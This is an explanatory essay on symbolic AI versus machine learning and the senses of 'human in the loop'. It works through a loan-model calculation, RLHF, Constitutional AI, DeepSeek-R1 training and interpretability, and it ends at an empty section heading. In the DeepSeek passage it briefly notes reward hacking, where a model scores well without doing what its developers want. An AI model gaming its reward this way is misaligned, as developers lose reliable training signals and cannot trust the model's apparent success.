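# Symbolic AI, machine learning and the place of human decisions

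## Symbolic AI, machine learning and the human in the loop

Symbolic AI and machine learning are the two main approaches to building artificial intelligence. In symbolic AI, people write facts and rules, and a computer reasons with them. In machine learning, people supply data and a procedure that fits a model to the data, and the finished system's behaviour comes from that fit. Writers on AI policy sometimes link this difference to control, crediting symbolic AI with keeping the "human in the loop" and worrying that machine learning takes the human out of it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the phrase means, and people use it in at least two ways.

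### Two ways of building AI

Tax software is the usual everyday example of symbolic AI. Tax experts and programmers write out a given year's tax rules, including levies, allowances and exceptions. The taxpayer enters an income and some personal circumstances, and the program applies the rules to calculate the tax. In *Artificial intelligence*, a study for the European Parliament's research service, Philip Boucher (2020) gives tax as an example of a task that suits symbolic AI, because the rules are strict, the quantities are unambiguous and the environment changes slowly. Highnam (2019), then deputy director of DARPA, the US military's research agency, used the same example before a US Senate subcommittee in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*.

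A program like this, which applies the rules of human experts to a narrow field, is called an expert system. Its rules often take the form "if this, then that, else something else". The word "symbolic" refers to reasoning such as "if X equals Y and Y equals Z, then X equals Z", which holds whatever the letters stand for. In fuzzy logic, a variant of symbolic AI, a statement such as "the patient has a fever" can have any truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), depending on the temperature reading, the patient's age and the time of day. Human experts still write the rules that set those values.

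A spam filter is an everyday example of machine learning. Users mark unwanted messages as spam, which produces labelled data, or examples paired with the right answer. A training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the model sorts messages much as the users did. If a user moves a good message out of the junk folder, that correction becomes another training example. Google reported in 2015 that Gmail misfiled 0.05 per cent of wanted mail. *How artificial intelligence works* (Boucher, 2019), an earlier briefing for the Parliament, defined machine learning as algorithms that improve their own performance "without humans directly encoding their expertise". A system that acquires its behaviour in this way is a learned system.

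Symbolic AI was widely used before machine learning was. Boucher calls it the main approach to AI applications from the 1950s to the 1990s. IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* places the peak of expert systems in the 1980s. Communications of the ACM's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that the leading methods from the 1960s to the 1980s were not based on statistics or probability. The ideas behind machine learning are about as old as symbolic AI, but developers did not apply them extensively until after 2000, when far more data became available. When Boucher trained as an AI programmer in 2005, his teachers still presented image and speech recognition as problems of encoding human expertise.

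Two desert races show what machine learning could do that handwritten rules could not. DARPA challenged engineers to build cars that would drive themselves across about 150 miles of California and Nevada. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles, partly because the vision systems could not tell a shadow from a rock. In 2005 five cars finished. In Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), John Launchbury, who directed DARPA's Information Innovation Office, attributed the improvement to machine learning. He also warned against dismissing symbolic AI, the older rule-based method, which had just done well in a DARPA contest for programs that find security flaws in software. Thermostats and advanced robots still use symbolic AI, and game-playing programs often combine it with machine learning.

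DARPA divides this history into three waves. It traced the first, "handcrafted knowledge", to the 1960s and the second, machine learning, to the 1990s (DARPA, 2018). The third, "contextual adaptation", was then a research aim to build machines that would recognise a new situation and adjust to it. Boucher's scheme is very similar. His 2019 briefing also has a symbolic first wave and a data-driven second wave, and his 2020 study cites DARPA for one version of the third, which would combine the power of neural networks with the explainability of expert systems.

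The waves differ in how knowledge gets into the machine, but people do a great deal of work in both of the first two. In *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, Prabhakar described engineers creating sets of rules in the first wave, and creating statistical models and training them on data in the second. Launchbury thought that the second wave's success had misled people into believing that a computer will just "learn things", when building and training the models takes a tremendous amount of effort. The question of who, if anyone, approves what the machine then does is separate and has its own vocabulary.

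### In, on and out of the loop

The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, reaches a decision and acts on it. A human is in the loop when a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when the system decides and acts without anyone approving or supervising individual decisions.

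A town that uses a program to handle applications for parking permits could have a clerk confirm each result before the letter goes out. It could let the program send the letters while a clerk watches the results on a screen and stops the process if something looks wrong. Or it could let the program run unsupervised and leave applicants to complain. The town could choose any of these arrangements for the same program, whether programmers wrote the permit rules by hand or trained a model on ten years of old applications.

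Boucher (2019) uses these terms in this way in *Why artificial intelligence matters*, a companion briefing of the same month. It distinguishes military systems in which a person always makes the key decisions from systems that a supervisor can interrupt, and from "fire and forget" systems that have no supervisor. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of the law on the subject, makes nearly the same distinctions and calls the last position "off the loop".

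Boucher's version is the stronger of the two because the human in the loop makes the decision. Crootof and colleagues require only that the person be "involved in" it, and that involvement can be slight. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) sorts the arrangements that go by this name into a range from trivial monitoring, through a single action at the end of the process, to involved interaction. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024), by contrast, argues that the label understates the person's role in many systems, where a human expert is in control and the AI only provides support, and that "AI in the loop" would describe those systems better.

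### Boucher's claim about symbolic AI

On the opening page of his 2019 briefing on how AI works, Boucher wrote that symbolic AI can be said to "keep the human in the loop". He hedged the claim and put the phrase in quotation marks, and he repeated the sentence almost unchanged in the 2020 study.

His reason is that such a system reaches decisions much as human experts do. Any intelligence it has comes directly from expertise that people have encoded. He adds that people can easily understand how it reached a specific decision, so they can spot a mistake and change the code. The 2020 study illustrates this with a symbolic "doctor", a short list of if-then rules about symptoms. A human expert could add a clause to it for a special case or for new medical knowledge.

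Boucher also writes that a symbolic system can carry out tasks by itself, but only in the ways people have instructed it to, and that it improves only when people intervene directly. In 2019 he wrote that these systems perform tasks "autonomously"; in 2020 he changed the word to "automatically", which fits his argument better. A tax program that processes a million returns overnight is automatic but not autonomous, because people have set the rules for what counts as income.

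He also acknowledges that a program that captured a doctor's knowledge would need millions of rules and would still miss much of what the doctor knows. The same property that keeps experts in the loop, in his sense, limits symbolic AI to orderly problems.

Machine learning removes the confinement in another way, by automating the learning process and, in the words of the 2020 study, "bypassing the human experts of first wave AI". The study's clearest example is translation. Early programmers tried to turn translators' expertise into rules, but the rules became too cumbersome. Developers of learned translation tools do not need to speak the languages or study their grammar. They train neural networks on texts that professionals have already translated, many of them at the European Parliament. The translators' work still matters as data, but nobody asks them to explain how they translate.

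In both his 2019 account of machine learning and the chapters of the 2020 study on how AI works and why it matters, Boucher insists that the engineer "retains an irreplaceable role" in designing the environment in which machines learn. He does not call learned systems "out of the loop" in either work. Others may conclude that these systems do leave humans out of the loop, but that requires a separate argument, since an expert can still approve every result from a system whose rules no expert wrote.

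### Author of the rules and decider of the case

Boucher's two briefings, published in the same month, use "in the loop" in different senses. In the first, the human in the loop writes the rules that determine in advance how the system will decide. In the second, the human makes or approves the decision in a particular case.

An author decides for a whole class of cases before any of them has come up. A decider looks at one case, including anything unusual about it, before the outcome takes effect. The author can change how the system treats everyone from then on, but usually does so because somebody has noticed a mistake, by which time someone may already have lost money or a job. The decider can prevent the mistake in that one case but doesn't change the rule.

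Boucher's own examples show that people can design a system's rules without approving each decision it makes. Directly after the sentence about the loop, he describes fuzzy-logic systems for trading stocks. They assess dozens of variables, follow rules that people designed, and then make and implement the decisions themselves. He also regards critical military systems, some of which run without supervision, as closer to advanced expert systems than to machine learning.

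Another of Boucher's examples shows why it can matter that no human makes the decision. He imagines a rule-based program that scores job applicants on education and experience alone. If its designers forgot about maternity leave, or gave too little credit for foreign degrees, the program could discriminate against women and foreign candidates, where a human selection committee would have made allowances. The program has all the virtues that Boucher finds in symbolic AI, because people wrote its rules and can read and repair them, but nobody would look at the gap in a rejected applicant's career and ask her about it.

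People who argue about control over AI mostly have in mind the person who makes the decision. Crootof and colleagues define the human in the loop as someone involved in "a single, particular algorithmic decision" because most regulators think this way. They count more than forty government policies in the United States that require human oversight or involvement. The European Commission's definition is stricter. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) reports that it requires human intervention in every decision cycle of the system, which the Commission itself called neither possible nor desirable.

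Züger and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to their own field, computer science, where it describes people who help develop and train a machine-learning model to make it more accurate. Like Boucher's rule authors, these people do their work before the system is applied to a particular case. But they work on learned systems, which supposedly have no human in the loop, and this counts against any simple link between the phrase and symbolic AI.

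Züger and colleagues would settle the confusion by widening the term to include everyone who has a significant effect on the quality of decisions at any stage of a system's life, from production to revision. Although Crootof and colleagues define the term narrowly, they call their own definition problematic because it hides the many other ways people shape an algorithm. The wide definition is fairer to these people, but less useful for finding out whether anybody could have stopped a particular refusal, because almost every system has a human in the loop if its designers count. Züger and colleagues also concede that what makes an influence "significant" is open to debate. Distinguishing the author from the decider avoids the difficulty, because one can then ask about each separately in any system.

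The questions of which technique a system uses and who makes the decision are easy to merge because the familiar examples differ in both respects. The 2020 study warns against confusing simple expert systems in advisory roles with complex data-driven algorithms that automatically implement decisions about individuals. The warning is sound, but the comparison leaves out the other two combinations of technique and role. In the table below, "advice" means that the system's output stays a proposal until a person approves it, and "automation" means that the output takes effect without approval, whether or not somebody is watching.

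| How the system gets its behaviour | A person decides the case (in the loop) | The system decides the case (on or out of the loop) |
|---|---|---|
| People write the rules | Rule-based advice | Rule-based automation |
| A model learns from data | Learned advice | Learned automation |

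## Where people make the decisions in each kind of system

A bank can automate decisions on small loans by writing a rule or by fitting a model to the records of past borrowers. If the answer goes straight to the applicant without a loan officer reviewing it, nobody decides the individual case in either system. People have still made many decisions in advance, but those decisions differ between the two systems, and often different people make them.

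### One loan, decided two ways

The rule-based program approves a loan if the applicant's monthly income is at least 3 times the monthly repayment and she has not recently defaulted. It refuses an applicant who has a clean record but earns 2.5 times the repayment. It will keep refusing everyone who earns 2.5 times the repayment, however many of them would have repaid, until someone at the bank edits the rule.

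The learned program is a logistic model, one of the simplest kinds of learned system. It multiplies the income ratio by a weight and adds a constant, the bias. A standard formula then turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1, which the bank treats as the probability of repayment. Suppose that training on past loans has produced a weight of 0.8 and a bias of −1, and that the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.75. For the same applicant the calculation runs:

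- sum = 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 = 1
- score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.731

The learned program refuses her too. Then the record of a similar borrower arrives, also at 2.5, who repaid. The training procedure counts a repaid loan as 1, so the model's error on this borrower is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. The procedure shifts both numbers in the direction that shrinks the error. The size of the shift depends on a setting called the learning rate, here 0.1:

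- new weight = 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.269 × 2.5 = 0.867
- new bias = −1 + 0.1 × 0.269 = −0.973
- new sum = 0.867 × 2.5 − 0.973 = 1.195
- new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.195)) = 0.768

The applicant now passes. Nobody at the bank wrote that change, and nobody approved it either if the bank lets updates take effect automatically.

The change also affects other applicants. Before the update, an applicant needed a ratio of about 2.62 to reach a score of 0.75, but afterwards about 2.39 is enough. The bank has in effect lowered its lending threshold, as if someone had edited the 3 in the rule, although the figure 2.39 appears nowhere in the program.

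If the similar borrower had defaulted, the error would have been larger, and the model would then have approved only applicants with a ratio of at least about 3.52. No sensible bank would let one borrower move its threshold that far. In practice, training spreads adjustments over many records, and engineers can choose a smaller learning rate. At a rate of 0.01, the repaid loan would have raised the applicant's score only to 0.735, and the program would still have refused her. The engineer who chose 0.1 therefore contributed to her approval, but quite possibly made that choice before she applied and without any view about people who earn 2.5 times their repayment.

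### Who fixes what

The table sets out who settles each part of the decision.

| Part of the decision | Rule-based loan program | Learned loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Lending staff choose income, repayment and default, and define "recent" | Engineers choose the inputs; training determines how much each one counts |
| Threshold | Lending staff write the 3 | People set the cutoff of 0.75; training determines which ratio reaches it |
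| Exceptions | A person adds a clause for each one | Unusual applicants get whatever score the weights produce |
| Goal | The authors have it in mind, but the rule does not state it | Engineers write it down as an objective, a measure of error to reduce |
| Updates | A person edits the rule | The training procedure changes the weights; people decide when it runs and whether the result takes effect |

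The row on goals shows that, contrary to the usual picture, the aim is more explicit in the learned system than in the symbolic one. The lending staff presumably chose 3 to avoid bad loans, but nothing in the program refers to bad loans. In the learned system, someone has to define the aim precisely enough for a computer to measure progress towards it.

The row on exceptions does not show that the two systems behave differently. The small model above does not use past defaults. Engineers could add them as a second input, and training would probably give them a negative weight. But a high enough income could then outweigh a recent default, which the rule never allows. A bank that wants defaults to disqualify applicants regardless of income has to write that rule by hand and apply it before the model runs.

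Zanzotto (2017), in *Human-in-the-loop Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted the two techniques much as Boucher did two years later. He wrote that programming "keeps humans in the loop", whereas in machine learning the programmers only select the learning model and the examples. This understates the engineers' role, because in the loan model they also decide what counts as a correct answer, what the model should optimise and what score is good enough.

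People first choose the data. The bank finds out whether people repay only when it lends to them, and before its weights changed, the model refused everyone with a ratio of 2.5. The borrower whose record changed the weights must have had an older loan or been approved by a loan officer who overruled the program. If the bank never lends to people with that ratio, it gets no direct evidence that it is turning away good borrowers. Someone has to decide whether to lend to a few of these applicants to find out.

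People also decide how to label the examples. A borrower who repaid everything four months late could be labelled 1 or 0, and that choice affects the model's predictions for future applicants. The engineers then choose an objective. The training step above uses a common one, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. For the borrower who repaid, the step reduces that penalty from 0.313 to 0.264. This objective rewards only accurate prediction of repayment, so if the bank also wants to treat groups of applicants alike, an engineer has to add that separately.

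Finally, somebody sets the cutoff, which is a business judgement and not a result of the training. At a score of 0.75, three borrowers in four should repay, so the bank breaks even when one default costs as much as it earns on three good loans. If the bank had set the cutoff at 0.73, the applicant would have got her loan on the first day, without any update.

Other people contribute to the result without deciding anything. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* describes active learning, in which the system selects the cases where its predictions are least certain and sends them to a person to label. A loan officer who labelled cases this way would influence future decisions, but the system would choose which cases she saw and would still make the decisions. Borrowers have even less say. The woman who repaid at 2.5 helped another applicant get a loan, and nobody told her. Zanzotto regards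 using people's work in this way without their knowledge as theft of knowledge, and wants systems to trace each decision back to the people who produced the data and pay them. He considers this a way of keeping people in the loop, though it would not give them a say in the decisions.

### Human input in the training of language models

Zanzotto's complaint fits language models better than it fits loans. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. The people who wrote the text supplied most of the information the model learned, but they were writing articles or arguing on forums and had no view about how a chatbot should behave. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a webpage is a different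 objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers therefore train the model further, and over the past decade they have tried several ways of specifying what they want.

In some machine learning systems, people choose which of two results they prefer. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method with Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a numerical reward for good behaviour. Usually an engineer has to write the formula for that reward. The researchers instead showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors worked from a one- or two-sentence description of the task and typically took three to five seconds per pair. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict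 their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training the system.

The reward model uses the same formula as the loan model. It gives each clip a total reward R, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If clip A's total is higher by 1, the predicted probability that a person will choose clip A is 0.731, the same as the applicant's first score. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until its predictions fit people's choices.

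People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the system's interactions with its environment. For the rest, the reward came from a model that predicted what they would have preferred. The algorithm also selected the pairs for people to judge, favouring those on which several versions of the reward model disagreed most. Most of the original tasks needed between thirty minutes and five hours of human time, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

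Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses and then ranked responses that the models had produced. The examples used about 13,000 training prompts and the rankings about 33,000. The last stage used another 31,000 prompts and no human labels, because the reward model scored the responses. The contractors preferred the responses of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had only 1.3 billion weights. A small amount of human judgement evidently had a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Contractors who had produced no training data liked the results about as much, which is somewhat reassuring, though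 OpenAI had hired them too.

Later the same year, in *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced part of this labour with about ten principles, which they wrote in ordinary English. A model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, criticised each answer against a principle, and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the one that better satisfied a principle, and the researchers used these choices to train the reward model. People supplied no labels for harmfulness, but they still labelled answers for helpfulness, and crowd workers judged the finished assistants.

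Bai and colleagues' case for principles is close to Boucher's case for symbolic AI. Anyone can read ten principles, whereas nobody can summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, and developers can change a principle without collecting new labels. But a principle is less exact than the loan rule, in which "at least 3 times" settles every application. A principle to prefer the less harmful answer leaves the model to work out what is harmful in each case. In terms of the table above, people fix the goal, and an AI judge supplies the thresholds and most of the exceptions. Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and that automating supervision further could obscure how decisions are made.

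A program can sometimes do the judging without any reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how its researchers trained a model called R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A program compared the final answers in mathematics with the known solution, ran submitted code against test cases, and gave a further reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. Each attempt then received credit according to how it compared with the other 15:

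credit = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the model's 16 attempts at a problem are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, standardising these rewards gives each right attempt about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The researchers did not show the model how to reason, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what it could discover. Its score on the AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

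People had returned to writing rules here, and DeepSeek calls the rewards "rule-based". The rules describe how to recognise a right answer but not how to find one. They also left out things the researchers turned out to care about. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, the researchers added thousands of examples of readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language, even though this reward slightly reduced performance. They also added reward models for helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model, not a person, had compared. The researchers used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer training could lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers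 want.

A program can't check an essay against a known solution, so in 2026 researchers have been extending the approach to such tasks with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), the rubrics contain human specialists' knowledge, and a language model helps write them. In *MatrixReward* (2026), one model writes three to five weighted criteria for each of 2,560 questions, a second model scores the answers, and a third learns from the scores. The researchers also use the second model as the judge when they test the third. People chose the questions and the models and gave the first model its instructions, and that model then set the standards for each answer.

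Companies appear to be adding newer kinds of human input to the older ones rather than replacing them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, lists training data that includes public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It also describes further training to align the model's behaviour with a written constitution, and crowd workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. The card's account of training gives no proportions, so readers can't tell from it whether the crowd workers' choices still have much influence.

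### Frozen models and models that keep learning

The loan model changed as soon as a new record arrived, but most language models do not work like this. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview for the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, complains that "the weights never change" while people talk to a language model. The interviewer objects that chatbots remember things about her. A product can do this by storing notes about a user and feeding them back to the model as text, which changes the model's output for that user but not its weights.

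Like the rule-based loan program, a frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay fixed after training, stays the same until somebody replaces it. The developer can therefore release the same version it tested. Anthropic, for example, saves snapshots of a model at various points in training and bases most of its published evaluations on the final one.

A system that keeps learning in use has no final version for its developers to test, and last month's test results apply only to the weights it had then. Examples include spam filters that train on users' corrections and the video recommenders in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* that adjust to feedback. The people responsible can still set limits on the learning. The bank could let its model update every night but require a manager's signature whenever the ratio needed for approval moves by more than 0.1.

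Nobody approved the update in the loan example, so that objection applies to continued learning rather than to learned systems in general. The bank could freeze its model and have a manager approve each new version. She could use the new weight of 0.867 and bias of −0.973 to work out, with a little algebra, that the threshold had fallen to 2.39. If the model had billions of weights, she couldn't work out what had changed this way and would have to rely on tests.

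Sutton and Javed regard freezing as a defect. They argue that the world is far more complex than any training set, so a capable system has to keep learning from what happens to it. Javed wants to "remove the humans from the loop", meaning the people who prepare and correct the training. He says that engineers decide which synthetic data is good, and that they notice and fix errors in simulators for self-driving cars. He asks who would generate the synthetic data if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. Javed sees this dependence as a bottleneck. So people were still making many of the decisions in supposedly automatic learning, and his proposal would hand those decisions to the system as well.

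### Why people stopped writing the rules

Written rules make it clear who decided what, but developers gave them up, mainly because they couldn't write enough of them. To build an expert system, someone has to interview the experts, turn their answers into rules, find the cases where the rules fail, and go back to the experts. Developers called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

The most ambitious attempt to write down common sense was Cyc, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984. His team recorded statements such as "a daughter is a child" and "people love their children". According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Cyc now holds more than 25 million of them. Other projects have drawn on it, but there are always more exceptions. Some people, for example, don't love their children. The article quotes the roboticist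 Leslie Kaelbling, who considers turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". Even the loan rule would soon need exceptions for applicants who earn most of their income in the summer or whose only default was the bank's mistake.

More interviews would not always help, because experts often cannot say how they do what they do. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." We recognise a friend's face among thousands but usually can't explain how, so a programmer can't get a rule for recognising faces by asking people.

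Machine learning avoids this problem because people can supply examples of a skill without describing it. Preference comparisons require even less of people. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks in which people can recognise the right behaviour but may be unable to demonstrate it. For example, many people can tell a good backflip from a bad one, but few of them could do one, let alone specify the forces at each joint of a robot.

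Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is stronger, because it would hold even if experts could explain everything. He argues that over 70 years, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, which helped at first, but then progress levelled off and more general methods that could use more computing power overtook them. His first example is chess, where massive search beat the world champion in 1997 while most computer-chess researchers were still trying to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed about twenty years later, with search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a DARPA competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-designed features. Sutton thinks this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while most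 researchers work as if the amount available to them were fixed.

*A Better Lesson*, a reply by the roboticist Brooks, appeared within about a week. It pointed out that successful image-labelling networks owed much of their performance to a human design decision. Engineers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so the network did not have to learn it. Where they had built in too little, the results could be poor. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no driver would make, because stop signs are red. Brooks argued that if engineers correct this with more training images and labels, they are building in knowledge just as surely as if they had programmed it. He called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without human involvement when people are putting their intelligence into it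 "in a different place and form".

Sutton and Brooks both seem largely right, because they are arguing about different things. Sutton's claim is about which methods perform best in the long run, and results since 2019 have mostly supported him. For instance, R1-Zero learned to reason without human demonstrations. Brooks's claim is about where the human work goes, and R1-Zero supports him too, since people chose its problems and wrote the programs that checked its answers. Language models are an awkward case for Sutton. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he said they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

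Sutton also told the journal Nature, which first published the Scientific American article, that adding a handmade symbolic element to today's AI "is probably a mistake". The article's counterexample is Stockfish, the best chess program, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. But people can write out the rules of chess completely, so Stockfish avoided the bottleneck that held back Cyc. Its success is a good reason to write down what we know exactly, but it gives little reason to try again with common sense.

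In 2019 Brooks could assume that people would do the relocated work, but that part of his reply is weaker in 2026. Models now write rubrics, compare answers and generate training data, so they make some of the choices that people made after the work moved from writing rules to training. The choices that people still make also differ in kind from their earlier ones. A lending manager who writes "at least 3 times" knows that she is turning away people who earn 2.5 times their repayment, and one of them can complain to her, while an engineer who picks a learning rate of 0.1 has no particular applicants in mind.

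## Why written rules are easier to understand, and when they are not

Suppose the applicant who earns 2.5 times her repayment complains about her refusal. If the bank uses the rule-based program, the manager can show her the line that requires 3 times. If it uses the small learned model, the manager can show her a weight, a bias and a score of 0.731, which is a worse explanation. If it uses a network with a hundred million weights, printing them all out would not help either of them understand the refusal. Boucher had this difference in mind when he wrote that people can easily understand how a symbolic system reached a decision. He was right about short lists of rules, but whether he was right about symbolic AI in general depends on how many rules there are and what the reader already knows.

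### From familiar concepts to corrections

Comprehensibility is how well a person can follow, predict and correct what a system does. The argument that rules are more comprehensible starts from the fact that they use concepts people already have. Lending staff, for example, talked about income, repayments and defaults long before anyone wrote the program. Each condition in a rule therefore has a meaning by itself, and a reader can understand the one about defaults without looking at the one about income. This lets her work through the conditions by hand with the applicant's figures and arrive at the same refusal as the program. If the refusal was a mistake, either a condition is wrong or one is missing, so a programmer can find the fault and correct it. If the applicant's only default was the bank's own error, the programmer adds an exception for that and leaves the rest of the rule alone.

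Training a large network on past loans produces weights rather than parts like these, and a single weight usually stands for nothing that anyone has a word for. Bolander (2019), in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, describes this as the difference between explicit and implicit models. A physicist who predicts where a ball will land from the laws of mechanics and aerodynamics has an explicit model, while someone who predicts it after watching many throws has an implicit one. People use both kinds, for example when they throw snowballs by feel or plan a dinner party by reasoning in words.

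Bolander gives an example of an implicit model going wrong. Instagram's image-recognition system blocked a photograph of a simnel cake, an Easter fruit cake topped with balls of marzipan, because it classified the picture as unacceptable nudity. The reason is easy to guess, but nobody could confirm it, because the classification came from millions of weights in combination. Engineers couldn't simply add a line about simnel cakes, so they could only train the network on more labelled pictures and, as Bolander puts it, "hope for the best". He contrasts this with Apple's Siri, which he counted as symbolic in 2019. If Siri kept misunderstanding a certain type of question, Apple's programmers could inspect the code, find out why and improve it.

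The comparison is a little unfair because a rule-based filter, though easy to correct, would hardly have worked. Bolander himself says that nobody could define unacceptable nudity precisely enough for a symbolic system. Engineers could add a handwritten exception for cakes after the network, but recognising the cakes would take another network. Bolander also thinks that more flexible systems inevitably leave people with less control, but the cake example alone does not show this.

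### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers called models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. He separated three things they might have in mind when they call a model transparent:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the model and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output.
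- **Decomposability:** every input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training method well enough to know, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

The table applies them to a rule list, a small decision tree and a large neural network. A decision tree is a chart of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict.

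| | Short rule list | Small decision tree | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person run it in her head? | Yes | Yes, by following one branch | No, there are far too many calculations |
| Does each part make sense? | Yes, if the conditions use familiar terms | Yes, if the questions do | Usually not |
| Do people understand the training method? | If people wrote the list, there was none, and the question becomes how they arrived at the rules | Often, since common methods add one question at a time | Engineers know each step, but can't guarantee in advance that training will work on a new problem |

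A model's steps can be easy to follow even when the reasons for them are unclear. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a decision tree that a training procedure built to recognise handwritten digits from the brightness of 784 pixels. Anyone can run the tree, since it takes at most three questions to reach a verdict. But the questions are about the brightness of particular pixels, and it isn't at all clear why the procedure chose those. The tree got 50 per cent of the digits right. A tree of the same size that used features people can recognise, such as the number of corners, made more sense but was much less accurate.

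Numbers that look meaningful can also mislead. Lipton gives the example of a simple model of flu risk with a weight for vaccination. The weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated. The 0.8 in the loan model is easy to interpret partly because that model has only one input.

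Lipton concluded that neither rule-based systems nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, and that an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. He added that human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal, but the process that produces those reasons may be separate from the one that produced her decision. A bank that replaces her with a network loses a person who can answer questions, which matters, but nobody could inspect how she reached her decisions.

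### Readable rules, unreadable systems

Twenty yes-or-no conditions allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, different cases. Checking one case a second without a break would take about twelve days. People can write rules for this many cases because each rule covers many at once. A rule that specifies three of the twenty conditions settles 131,072 cases. The results surprise people for the same reason, since whoever wrote the rule probably had only a few of those cases in mind.

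A decision tree with twenty levels of yes-or-no questions can have as many as 1,048,576 outcomes, but each applicant has to answer only twenty questions to reach hers. Lipton notes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of one path through it. A loan officer checking one refusal can follow its path even in a huge tree, but a manager who wants to change a question near the top needs to know how the change will affect everyone whose path passes through it. So as a rule-based system grows, people may still be able to follow its decisions long after they can no longer predict what an edit will do.

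Rules also interact. Suppose the bank splits its loan policy into two rules:

- Refuse anyone who has recently defaulted.
- Approve anyone who earns at least 3 times the repayment.

An applicant who defaulted last year and earns 4 times her repayment fits both rules. If the program stops at the first rule that fits, it refuses her, but it would approve her if the rules were in the opposite order. A reader could therefore understand both rules and still not know the bank's policy. Somebody will notice the conflict when there are only two rules, but a system with 6,200 rules has more than 19 million pairs to check.

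The computer manufacturer DEC used an expert system called XCON to work out which components an order needed and how they fitted together. Soloway and colleagues (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but DEC was finding it harder and harder to change, and developed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier. Wright (1993) puts the yearly change at 40 to 50 per cent of the product knowledge and describes maintenance as expensive. DEC's experience was not unusual. According to *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a technical report from 1987, programmers of large rule-based systems repeatedly found that rules applied when they shouldn't, or in the wrong order, and that a program's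 behaviour was awkward to change.

The XCON example counts against Boucher's picture of an expert who spots a mistake and changes the code. In a system of this size, someone who finds the faulty line still has to work out which other rules depended on it. The example doesn't show that DEC should have used machine learning, because much of XCON's upkeep came from DEC's changing products, and a learned system would have needed updating too.

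### The reasons that MYCIN's rules left out

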